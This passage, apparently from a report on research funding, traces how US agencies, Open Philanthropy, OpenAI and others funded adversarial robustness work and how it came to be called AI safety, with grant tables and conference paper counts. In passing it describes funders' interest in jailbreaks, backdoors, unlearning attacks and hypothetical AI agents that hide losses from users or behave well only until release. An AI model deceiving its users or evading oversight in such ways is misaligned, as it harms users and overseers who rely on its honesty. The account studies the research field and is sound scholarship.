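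Chen and colleagues expect the divide to depend increasingly on budgets, access to models and companies' openness about their systems, as well as on GPU ownership. *After the Award* (2026) lists several companies' access programmes for academics. Besiroglu and colleagues thought academics were well placed to criticise large models because they were independent of the companies that build them. Automated testing does not change that independence, but a group that can only afford to test a model with the developer's free credits is less independent than one that pays for its own access.

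## What did federal research money ask for?

The US government supported machine learning groups mostly through grants and contracts, and computing time was a small part of its support. Before 2023, the agencies that funded robustness research usually did so to make systems more secure.

### Robustness as a security problem

In *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for a four-year programme on deception attacks, which manipulate a machine learning system's inputs to make it misbehave. An attacker might alter a digital image, as in most academic work, or put stickers on a street sign. DARPA took much the same view of the field as the researchers who had been breaking published defences. It described an arms race in which attacks kept overtaking defences, and a field that was growing pessimistic. It thought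 adversarial training was promising, but slow and able to protect only against one chosen kind of change to the input.

DARPA therefore refused to pay for defences against a single attack. It wanted a theory of what makes models vulnerable, general defences, and tests in realistic scenarios. Teams had to work on still images and also on audio or video. They had to use published attacks rather than invent new ones. To keep the tests objective, no organisation could build both the defences and the framework for evaluating them. HarmBench later introduced both a defence and an evaluation framework in one paper, which is normal in academic machine learning but would have broken DARPA's rule.

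Some of this money went to well-known academic robustness groups. Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland shared $3.1 million and planned defences with mathematical guarantees, according to Herd's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. Georgia Tech joined a team led by Intel, which described the work as cybersecurity. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, researchers from the University of Chicago, Google, IBM and elsewhere released public tools, including a testbed and sample defences for others to practise on. The word "safety" did appear at least once, when DARPA (2021) called deception attacks a "safety challenge" in an article that mentioned self-driving cars, where a security failure can cause an accident.

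NSF also paid for this research out of a cybersecurity budget, through Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, one of its largest programmes. By the programme's tenth year NSF had made more than 3,800 awards, about 200 of them in that year. One of the programme's awards went to a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning at six universities, which UC San Diego's *$10M grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2018) announced in October. Penn State, which led the center, put the grant at $9.98 million over five years. The center's members included Percy Liang of Stanford, who had worked on the certified defence of 2018, and Dawn Song of Berkeley. According to UVA Security Research Group's *Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, they were to study the "security risks" of using machine learning and find ways to manage them. So by 2018 a group could win a large cybersecurity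 grant under the name "trustworthy machine learning".

### Who paid for the 2023 chatbot attack?

This older money funded work on a new subject, the automatic jailbreak attack that Zou and colleagues released in July 2023. Federal award numbers usually include a year, and judging by those in the paper's acknowledgements, the DARPA agreement dates from 2015, the NSF award from 2019 and the Army grant from 2021.

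In 2015 no chatbot resembled the ones that Zou and colleagues attacked, so DARPA can't have had that experiment in mind. An academic grant typically pays for a student's time over several years, and students and professors may change direction before it runs out. Security money helped pay for a paper that became central to AI safety, apparently without any funder asking for the change. An acknowledgement is a crude record, though, because it doesn't show how much each funder gave or what the money bought.

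### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF was preparing its own safety programme before ChatGPT was released. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on an effective altruism forum, says that the announcement followed "a year of negotiation". NSF published the call in February 2023, so the talks probably began in early 2022. The talks were with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme.

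The programme was called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, or SLES. A learning-enabled system is one with a machine learning component, such as a self-driving car or a tool that helps doctors make a diagnosis. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) said that "developers must ensure that when deployed, undesirable system behaviors do not arise". These behaviours included crashes and wrong predictions, as well as failures that would go unnoticed at the time, such as a model reporting high confidence about inputs unlike any it had seen, or a system "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last of these fairly describes misalignment, and it would cover the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that switches off its own vision.

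NSF wanted more evidence of safety than good results on a fixed set of tests. If a delivery robot completes 10,000 test runs without hitting anyone, its makers can say with 95% confidence that it would hit someone in fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000. But this holds only if real runs resemble the tests, and an icy pavement may be unlike any test. Applicants therefore had to state in plain English what safety meant for their whole system, list their assumptions about its surroundings, and produce rigorous evidence that the system would be safe under those assumptions. NSF also welcomed ways to detect unexpected hazards during use and, where necessary, to inspect a model's internal logic.

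Much of this resembles the agenda that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, which emphasized rare events and monitoring. NSF also excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly by making them better at standard tasks, a restriction similar to the Center for AI Safety's rule about general capabilities. The Center says it helped to start the fund, which probably explains some of the resemblance.

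However, NSF left one of the 2021 agenda's main topics out of the programme, which Hendrycks's own organisation had helped to create. The agency declared that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". The most likely reason is that Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace already funded such work.

### What the exclusion meant in practice

A group could apply for money to protect a car's vision system from snow on road signs, but not from stickers an attacker had put on them. Both projects might use the min-max formula of Mądry's group. The set of allowed changes, S, would contain what the weather might do to the sign in the first project and what an attacker might do to it in the second.

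Some of the funded researchers borrowed tools from work on attacks. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania won a grant to make robots safer and planned to test their work on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue exercise. In an interview for *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), Matni said they might try adversarial training, which he described as picking out "the worst thing that you might see". His example was an accident rather than an attack. The robot might step on a patch of oil and slip, and data from that fall would teach it more than hours of walking on flat ground. Another grant, at the University of Virginia, had "adversarial scenarios" in its title, meaning rare but realistic road situations that would make a self-driving car fail.

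A robustness group could therefore still use its favourite algorithm despite the exclusion, but it had to replace the attacker with a realistic environment and explain the safety of a whole system. Many such groups had tested only an image classifier. For grants of more than $800,000, the group also had to experiment on a working system, or NSF would return its proposal unread. Meeting these requirements meant changing the research question, which took much more work than changing the title.

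The programme also required every proposal's title to begin with "SLES", for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, so every funded project had "safe" attached to it. Recipients had to credit NSF's partners in their publications. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had little say over who won grants. Their staff could watch the review process, read the reviews without the reviewers' names, and see information from progress reports, but NSF made the decisions.

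### Who won the grants?

NSF had announced 11 awards, worth $10.9 million, by December 2023, when Mallon described that year as the programme's first. There was no earlier group of winners. These are the projects in NSF's announcement:

| Universities | What the project studies |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting data unlike the data a model learned from |
| Princeton | Monitoring robots and self-driving cars, and stepping in when necessary |
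| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Learning systems that run power networks in rare conditions |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning under precise mathematical constraints |
| Harvard | Mathematical assurances that generative AI such as ChatGPT will keep to its intended behaviour |
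| Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes and obstacles |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Using what a system meets in the world to improve its design |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software |
| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Checking the safety of autonomous systems in uncertain surroundings |
| UCLA, Illinois | Checking and enforcing safety limits on AI that generates sequences |

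Eight of the 11 projects are mainly about machines or networks that act in the physical world, or about the reinforcement learning used to control them. Naira Hovakimyan, who led the Illinois and South Carolina project, is a professor of mechanical engineering, according to Tucker. Augusta University, in Georgia, received a grant of $270,913, and its *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes tests on small self-driving race cars. The Wisconsin project, on spotting unfamiliar inputs, was closest to the subjects that trustworthy machine learning groups already studied. The UCLA and Illinois project also covered some of those groups' concerns, since it aimed to prevent discrimination as well as to align AI with human values.

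The programme's own investigators described themselves similarly. They met other researchers in Philadelphia in February 2025, at a workshop organised by Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) places most of them in control theory (keeping a machine's behaviour within limits), cyber-physical systems (machines run by software) and formal methods (proving that a system meets its specification). Engineers in these fields had used "safety" for decades, usually about aircraft and robots, so they had no need to rename their work, though some now had money from a funder whose main concern was advanced AI.

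A second round of grants in 2024 included at least one project on chatbots. Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois received $800,000 to detect and reduce false, inconsistent and harmful answers (Adams, 2024, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*). Their work under this safety grant would feed into an existing course that used the older name, Trustworthy Machine Learning.

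Georgia Tech won its first SLES grant in the same round. The grant gave Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, an aerospace engineer, $400,000 to help learning systems such as drones cope with wind and obstacles. He also received $480,000 from the Army Research Office to work on decision-making in conflict, where an opponent is trying to disrupt the system. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* lists both projects. One researcher could thus use safety funding to work on accidents and military funding to work on attackers, much as NSF's division of topics implied.

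### The executive order and the AI Safety Institute

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development of AI, a title that joined three terms academics had mostly used for separate kinds of work. The order defined red-teaming as a structured search for flaws, often by people using adversarial methods, that might find discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour and risks of misuse. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for such tests, and NSF to launch the computing pilot and fund a network for privacy research.

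For universities, these were mostly signals about which subjects mattered. An executive order can direct agencies, but only Congress can give them money. The order's best-known requirement applied to companies, which had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their red-team tests. Several university groups knew how to attack such a model, but none was going to train one. Four A100 GPUs, a typical academic's share, would need about 2,500 years at top speed to perform 10²⁶ operations.

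Two days after the order, Vice President Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. Congress later let NIST spend up to $10 million on it in the 2024 budget year, about as much as NSF planned to spend on one round of SLES. The Institute was to test advanced models and develop ways to measure their dangers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release.

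In February 2024 NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits to support the Institute. Members worked on subjects such as red-teaming and measuring what a model can do. They joined through cooperative research agreements. US law allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities under these agreements, but not funds. A university that joined got contacts and some influence over future guidelines, but still had to find money for its research elsewhere.

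In 2025 the Trump administration revoked the order and renamed the Institute. Before then, the two had probably affected researchers' vocabulary more than their funding. A professor could use the President's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" in a proposal without taking a view on whether AI might cause human extinction. This may have appealed to groups that were uncomfortable with the effective altruists' version of safety, but nobody appears to have asked them whether it did.

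### Did federal money move the robustness groups?

SLES could hardly have been the main cause. The summer 2023 papers on jailbreaks came out before the programme had announced any awards, and most of its grants went to engineers from other fields. The programme was also small. The six-university security center of 2018 received almost as much as all 11 first-round SLES projects combined. Funding for security research also remained available, so groups that studied attacks had no financial need to call them a safety problem.

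The funding may also have influenced groups that never received it, which the list of winners wouldn't show. A robustness group might have rewritten its plans in terms of safety, lost the competition and kept using the new language in its next proposal and its papers. NSF does not publish the proposals it rejects, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened. It was probably uncommon among groups that worked only on attacks, because NSF told them in the call not to apply.

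The end of DARPA's programme could have mattered too. The call went out in 2019 and the programme was to last four years, so its contracts would have ended in about 2023 or 2024, just as NSF and the White House were using "safe" in the names of new programmes. A group looking for its next grant then had some reason to choose that word. But the timing would fit equally well if chatbots had already changed what the group wanted to study.

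By 2025 even the researchers around SLES treated attacks as part of safety. One of the four working groups at the Philadelphia workshop discussed attacks and defences, including jailbreaks, poisoned training data and the theft of private information. The workshop report lists resistance to adversaries as one of three broad kinds of safety, along with keeping a system within set limits and earning its users' trust. Like Gilmer and colleagues in 2018, it also criticizes robustness research for relying too much on small changes to images, when real cameras have to work in rain and fog.

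That workshop had invited specialists in language and machine learning theory because the grant-holders came from a narrow range of fields. Some participants, such as Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA and Huan Zhang of Illinois, were established robustness researchers. Its report argues that companies neglect safety because it is hard to make money from, and that government should therefore pay academics to study it, a policy that would benefit the people making the argument. But they were asking for a broader programme than NSF had designed, one that also covered attackers, which suggests that by then the researchers were moving NSF's definition of safety closer to their own.

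## What did AI companies and private funders offer academics?

The National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million over two years on its safety programme. In 2025 Open Philanthropy expected to spend about twice that in five months, through one call for proposals on AI safety. AI companies and other private funders also offered grants, prizes, and free use of their models. Much of the money was for subjects that robustness and interpretability groups already studied, but each funder decided which version of a subject to pay for.

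### Two calls from one funder

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* closed in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. Anyone, inside or outside a university, could apply for up to $1 million over two years. Its four subjects were measuring risks, improving the human feedback that models learn from, interpretability, and making models truthful. The call did not cover adversarial robustness, which Open Philanthropy had funded through separate grants in 2021, including one to Mądry at MIT.

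Open Philanthropy gave applicants two to five pages to describe their planned steps, the result they hoped for, and how that result would reduce the risk. They had to explain how the project would help prevent certain failures, such as a system behaving well only until its developers release it, or show that it would lower the risk of AI systems gaining power and leaving people with little or no control over what happens next. Open Philanthropy advised them to spend most of their pages on the science but promised to examine critically their account of how the project would reduce the risk.

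Open Philanthropy recommended $15.7 million for the winners, who included David Bau of Northeastern, Ruth Fong of Princeton and Samuel Bowman of New York University. So in early 2022, when Hendrycks thought researchers would lose credibility by mentioning extinction, established American professors were telling a funder how their work might prevent a loss of human control. The applications were private and carried less reputational risk than a published paper.

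The second call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), was much bigger. It offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million and budgeted roughly $40 million, with more available if enough good applications came in. Applicants first submitted a 300-word note. The money could pay for access to commercial models, salaries, or a new professor's first laboratory. The deadline was in April 2025, but Open Philanthropy accepted some late applications until July. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has not announced another call, but MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a research placement there, mentions drafting part of a future one.

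In 2025 Open Philanthropy was less insistent that applicants discuss catastrophe, telling them only that "we may ask you to connect your proposal to these motivations". Staff still worried about AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, and they added a section on superintelligence. But they had also written detailed criteria for each subject, which partly replaced that discussion. An applicant who met the criteria could leave catastrophe out of the proposal.

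Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, had moved its list of research areas closer to the robustness groups' work. The first five of the 21 areas came under the heading "Adversarial machine learning", which was the name of the groups' old field, at a time when academics were adopting the word "safety". Open Philanthropy marked four of those five as favourites. Seven more areas were about examining what happens inside a model. None of the 21 was about fairness or privacy.

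### What an old subject needed in order to qualify

The criteria are in a companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025). This table compares them with the usual academic version of each subject.

| Subject | Usual academic version | What Open Philanthropy wanted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Count how often a chatbot complies with harmful requests | Inputs that make a model competently pursue a forbidden goal, preferably with no attacker involved |
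| Backdoors | An attacker corrupts part of the training data | An attacker with full control of the model's weights |
| Defences | Any combination of training and filters | A single model that behaves better without filters around it |
| Unlearning | Delete one person's data | Remove facts so thoroughly that an attacker who has the weights cannot recover them |
| Interpretability | Explain a prediction | Use a model's internals to do something useful, ideally better than methods that ignore them |

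Some of these criteria were strict conditions, and others were preferences, such as the one for jailbreaks that occur without an attacker. Open Philanthropy said it was more interested in safety, meaning violations that arise when nobody is trying to cause them, than in security, which put much of the existing jailbreak literature at a disadvantage. A study in the style of HarmBench would also have struggled to meet the condition about competence.

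Open Philanthropy set that condition because it predicted that mistakes would disappear as models improved. An AI agent that books the wrong flight would probably get it right with a better model, but one that hides a loss from its user over several weeks might hide it more successfully. It wanted to fund research on the second kind of failure, though it admitted that there is no sharp boundary between the two.

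For defences, it wanted alternatives to adversarial training, which it thought made language models less capable and protected them poorly against new attacks. One alternative was a small change to the formula of Mądry's group:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta,\ h(x)+\delta,\ y\big)\Big]$$

Here h(x) is the list of activations that the prompt x produces at a hidden layer, and y is the response the developer wants, such as a refusal. In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes these activations rather than the input, which the attacker changes in the original version. The trainer therefore never has to find a prompt that makes the attack succeed.

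The hard part is choosing which changes to allow. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and over ordinary text the first varied between −10 and 10 and the second between −0.1 and 0.1. A limit of 1 in every direction would cover little of the first activation's range but would let the second move far beyond anything a real prompt could cause. Open Philanthropy suggested replacing this spherical limit with an ellipsoid stretched to match how activations vary. A specialist in image robustness already had the skills to start on that problem.

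Unlearning research changed more, because Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to give an attacker the model's weights and some of the removed facts. The attacker would retrain the model on those facts and test it on the others. If a developer removed 1,000 unrelated facts about viruses and the attacker retrained the model on 800 of them, better answers about the other 200 would show that those facts were still in the weights. Open Philanthropy reported that existing methods "utterly fail" at this. The test addresses the risk that a thief could recover a model's knowledge of virology. Researchers working on a different problem, such as how a hospital can delete a patient's record, would have had to look elsewhere for money.

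### OpenAI's grants for superalignment

OpenAI launched its own grants on 14 December 2023, according to *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023), a For Our Posterity post by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped set them up. "Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and for its team working on the problem. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was a partner in the $10 million programme.

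OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to university laboratories, non-profits and individuals. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants did not need experience in alignment. OpenAI was most interested in whether weak supervisors can train stronger models, in interpretability that might lead to a lie detector, and in using AI to help people check AI. It listed adversarial robustness among other possible subjects. Mądry, who by then worked at OpenAI, was one of the people credited on the page. OpenAI also described controlling much smarter systems as "a solvable machine learning problem", which is more inviting to machine learning professors than most accounts of superintelligence.

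Applications closed on 18 February 2024. In May OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team, less than a year after announcing it (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) listed Collin Burns, another member of the group behind the grants, among the researchers who had left by August.

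Universities were still announcing grants after OpenAI broke up the team. In September 2024 the University of Virginia announced that OpenAI was funding Yu Meng, a computer scientist, to help prepare for superintelligence, probably under this programme. In November Oxford announced a grant to its engineering department. OpenAI had promised to answer applicants within four weeks of the deadline, so it may have chosen the winners before it broke up the team. Even so, by the time of these announcements OpenAI had lost the people who asked for the research.

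Demand for the grants was high. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) gives an acceptance rate below 2%. If grants averaged $500,000, the programme could fund 20, which at that rate would imply more than 1,000 applications. The rate comes from a winner's press release, but even half as many applications would mean that hundreds of groups had written proposals about aligning superhuman machines.

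### Free credits, a shared fund and a contest

Companies' access programmes offered much less money but were easier to enter. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gave up to $1,000 of credit for using its models and was open to subjects including fairness, robustness and alignment. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gave credits specifically for work on AI safety and alignment. At $10 per million tokens, $1,000 would cover sending HarmBench's 510 requests to a chatbot about 380 times. That is plenty for a student's first paper on attacks but too little to train a model. Academics were already drawn towards testing because computing was scarce, and these programmes reinforced that.

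On 25 October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million. The four companies, two foundations, Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn contributed, according to Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). The fund pays for independent research that reduces risks to public safety and for standard tests of what advanced models can do. It made its first grants in 2024. For the second round it chose from more than 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and the recipients included groups at Illinois and Morgan State.

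At first the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund independently of the companies. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund itself since then, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. An industry body now funds independent evaluation of its own members' products. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

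Amazon gave ten university teams $250,000 each to compete in its Trusted AI Challenge, which it later renamed the Nova AI Challenge. It left the word "safety" out of the name. Five teams built coding assistants that were supposed to refuse to write malicious or insecure code, and the other five tried to make them write it. The contest had the same attack-and-defence structure as earlier adversarial machine learning research, but the targets were language models and Amazon chose the harm. It ended in the summer of 2025, when a team from Purdue won the attacking half and a team from Illinois won the defending half.

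### "Trustworthy" in 2026

Schmidt Sciences opened two calls in 2026. One, for the science of trustworthy AI, offered up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million for larger projects, over one to three years. It closed on 17 May, with decisions planned for the summer. Researchers anywhere could apply, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. The other, a pilot, offered $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability research. Its purpose was to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

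The agenda for the first call, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), changes what "trustworthy" covers. It uses misalignment as "a unifying lens" and treats a lack of robustness to changed conditions as one of several kinds of failure. Its three aims are to understand misalignment, to develop tests and remedies that still work in new situations, and to oversee systems that outperform their supervisors or interact with each other. Robustness researchers will recognise much of this, but they used to ask whether a model would generalise to new data, whereas Schmidt Sciences wants to know what a model will pursue under pressure or when its constraints change.

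The agenda gives applicants some help in making the connection by comparing misalignment to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to go with the right answer, as the classifier in the LIME paper relied on snow to spot wolves. Applicants didn't have to address any of the listed questions exactly, but UVic's *Science of Trustworthy AI RFP* (2026) required them to explain how their work advanced the science of trustworthy AI. Open Philanthropy had required a similar explanation in 2022, but about the loss of human control, so a researcher embarrassed by that subject could more easily write the 2026 version.

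American academics could also apply abroad. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It chose its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications in 42 countries. They include three Stanford professors who work on decision-making and statistics, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, has $12 million from Open Philanthropy for grants, but it can consider only researchers nominated by trusted experts, according to its *Grantmaking* page. It gave one grant to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley to explain the decisions of superhuman systems in games such as chess and Go.

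### Who may test the companies' models?

Studying jailbreaks on a commercial chatbot usually violates the company's terms. Abuse-detection software can't easily distinguish researchers from criminals, and the company can end a study halfway through by suspending the researcher's account.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, if they tested models in good faith and followed rules for reporting what they found. To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, a company could let universities or another outside body vouch for researchers, or offer an independent appeal against suspensions. Longpre and colleagues thought access programmes were a poor substitute because the companies chose who took part and could reject a critic without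 giving that as the reason. Several hundred people signed an open letter in support of the proposal.

The companies offered less than the proposal asked for. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. This protection does not prevent account suspensions, which are a more likely problem than lawsuits for most academics. Companies reasonably object that exempting everyone who claims to be a researcher would make their safeguards largely ineffective, so it matters who vouches for researchers.

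Several leading researchers went to work for the companies or joined their boards. Mądry took leave from MIT and in 2023 became head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks from the company's models. He moved to other work at OpenAI in 2024. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 while keeping his post at Carnegie Mellon, and soon chaired the board's safety committee. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had set up the committee weeks after breaking up the superalignment team, and at first led it himself (Morris 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Carlini, by contrast, had worked in industry since his doctorate when he moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025.

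These moves put people who knew how easily defences break in a position to do something about it. Kolter complained in 2023 that companies did little more than block the exact text his group had published, and as a committee chair he can demand more. But his students now study chatbots made by a company he helps to govern, which readers have to take into account even if it never affects a result. A young researcher who hopes for a job at one of these companies also has a reason to be careful about how she criticises it.

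### Did the money change what groups studied?

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that it had seen many researchers switch into safety research and do important work, but it gave no numbers. The best-documented individual case suggests a smaller effect. OpenAI gave Oxford a grant for a proposal built around the existing research agenda of a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, though he may have developed that agenda with such grants in mind. His supervisor, Philip Torr, who holds a chair in computer vision, described the project as part of his group's "AI Safety efforts".

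University press offices also did some of the reframing. Virginia's announcement began with superintelligence, then mentioned algorithmic bias and security risks, neither of which OpenAI had listed among its research directions. Readers would have thought these were all one subject.

Open Philanthropy's 2022 winners were well placed to take up alignment before chatbots made it popular, as was Mądry, whose robustness research it had funded from 2021. In jailbreak research, academics seem to have influenced the funder instead. They published the main results in 2023, partly with federal security money, and Open Philanthropy made jailbreaks one of its preferred topics in 2025. Its criteria may then have pushed some of these academics from studying attacks on chatbots to studying agents that misbehave unprompted.

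Funders judge their own influence poorly because they pick people who already want to do the work. The AI Security Institute, which shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, could do better by comparing the funded groups with the roughly 40 it turned down. If those 40 publish as much on alignment as the funded groups, the money mostly paid for research that would have happened anyway.

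## How much has safety research grown at academic conferences?

Most machine learning research appears at a few large conferences, and their programmes show what researchers study and what they call it. New names for research areas tend to appear first at workshops, the small meetings that outside organisers hold alongside a main conference.

### Workshops, tracks and submission categories

In 2016, ICML hosted a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". By 2019, ICLR had one on "Safe Machine Learning", and AAAI, a general AI conference, had one on "Artificial Intelligence Safety", so academics could have used the word "safety" for their work well before ChatGPT. The Center for AI Safety held its NeurIPS workshop in December 2022. In 2024, ICML hosted "Next Generation of AI Safety", NeurIPS hosted "Safe Generative AI", and ICLR hosted "Secure and Trustworthy Large Language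 Models".

The ICLR title kept the vocabulary of security and privacy researchers, who had just founded their own conference. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) first met in February 2023. Its name leaves out "safety", but others would use that word for much of its content. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to identify conference papers on AI safety or AI ethics. They selected 112 of SaTML's 130 papers (86%), compared with 7% of NeurIPS papers.

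*From Interpretability to Control* (2026) reviews the first six years of TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthiness for language researchers. It finds comparable papers at the main language conferences by searching titles for 30 words related to trust, including "jailbreak", "alignment" and "safety". Different studies can therefore count the same jailbreak paper towards the growth of trustworthy language processing or of AI safety.

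AAAI changed its official categories as well as its workshops. In 2023 it opened a special track on "Safe and Robust AI". The 2024 version was called "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI", and in 2025 there was a track on "AI Alignment". A robustness group could submit to the 2023 track without rewording its paper, because the organisers had put "safe" next to the term the group already used.

At ICLR, authors choose a primary area for each submission from a fixed list. In 2024 the list included "Societal Considerations including Fairness, Safety, Privacy". *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that this area received 535 papers, less than a tenth of all submissions. By 2025 the organisers had put "alignment" at the front of the area's name, so every paper submitted there was filed under alignment, even if it was about private training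 data.

The names of a conference's subject areas matter because organisers use the areas to find reviewers. Suppose a group has a new way to detect poisoned training data. If the closest area is "security", reviewers will probably ask how much data the attacker controls and what the attack costs, so the group writes an introduction about attackers. If the closest area is "safety", the group has a reason to open with models that misbehave unexpectedly and mention the attacker later, even though the experiments are the same. Nobody appears to have measured how often authors do this, though a researcher could compare the abstracts that the same groups submitted before and after a conference renamed an area.

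It matters for counting too, since the largest studies of the field classify papers by their titles and abstracts.

### A count of 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, collected the main-track papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three cover ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). They collected the papers to test an argument about race, but their data are also the most detailed record of when safety research grew.

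A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or everything else. Silva and Oduro preferred this to a keyword search because "alignment" can mean lining up two images and "bias" can be a purely statistical term. They defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. In the first pass, the model kept doubtful papers in the ethics or safety classes. In the second, a related model with longer instructions classified safety as each paper's main goal, one of two equal goals or a side note. Silva and Oduro dropped papers where it was a side note, which reduced the 3,172 candidate safety papers to 2,182.

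| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The conferences were growing at the same time. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 12,026 papers at five leading conferences in 2024, ten times as many as in 2014. A subject can easily produce more papers every year in a field like that without becoming any more popular. To separate the two effects, divide the growth in safety papers into growth of the conferences and growth in safety's share:

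$$\underbrace{\frac{1{,}282}{34}}_{37.7}\;=\;\underbrace{\frac{20{,}160}{6{,}946}}_{2.9}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{6.36\%}{0.49\%}}_{13.0}$$

If safety had kept its 2020 share, these conferences would have accepted about 99 safety papers in 2025. They accepted 1,282, so nearly all of the increase came from the rising share.

The figure of 13 is sensitive to small changes in the count because the starting number is very small. Ten more safety papers in 2020 would have cut it to 10. According to Silva and Oduro, the looser first-pass count runs about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final count in every year. That puts safety's share at a little over 2% in 2020 and about 8% in 2025, so it grew three or four times. Both counts show a rise of about six percentage points, which is the safer figure to quote.

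### How reliable are the labels?

Silva and Oduro had a second language model, from a different family, repeat the work on a sample. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is how often the raters agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first pass, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, but kappa was only 0.46, which implies that chance would have produced about 72% agreement. So this second decision, which removed almost a third of the candidate safety papers, is the least certain step in the count.

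One of the two authors then read the papers on which the models disagreed. She sided with the main model in 29 of 34 disagreements about side notes, but in only 12 of 30 about the first pass. In the other 18, the main model had kept a paper that she would have dropped. This check relies on her judgement alone and doesn't cover papers on which both models made the same mistake. Such errors could produce the growth in the table only if they changed a great deal from year to year, and nothing suggests that they did.

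### When did the increase come?

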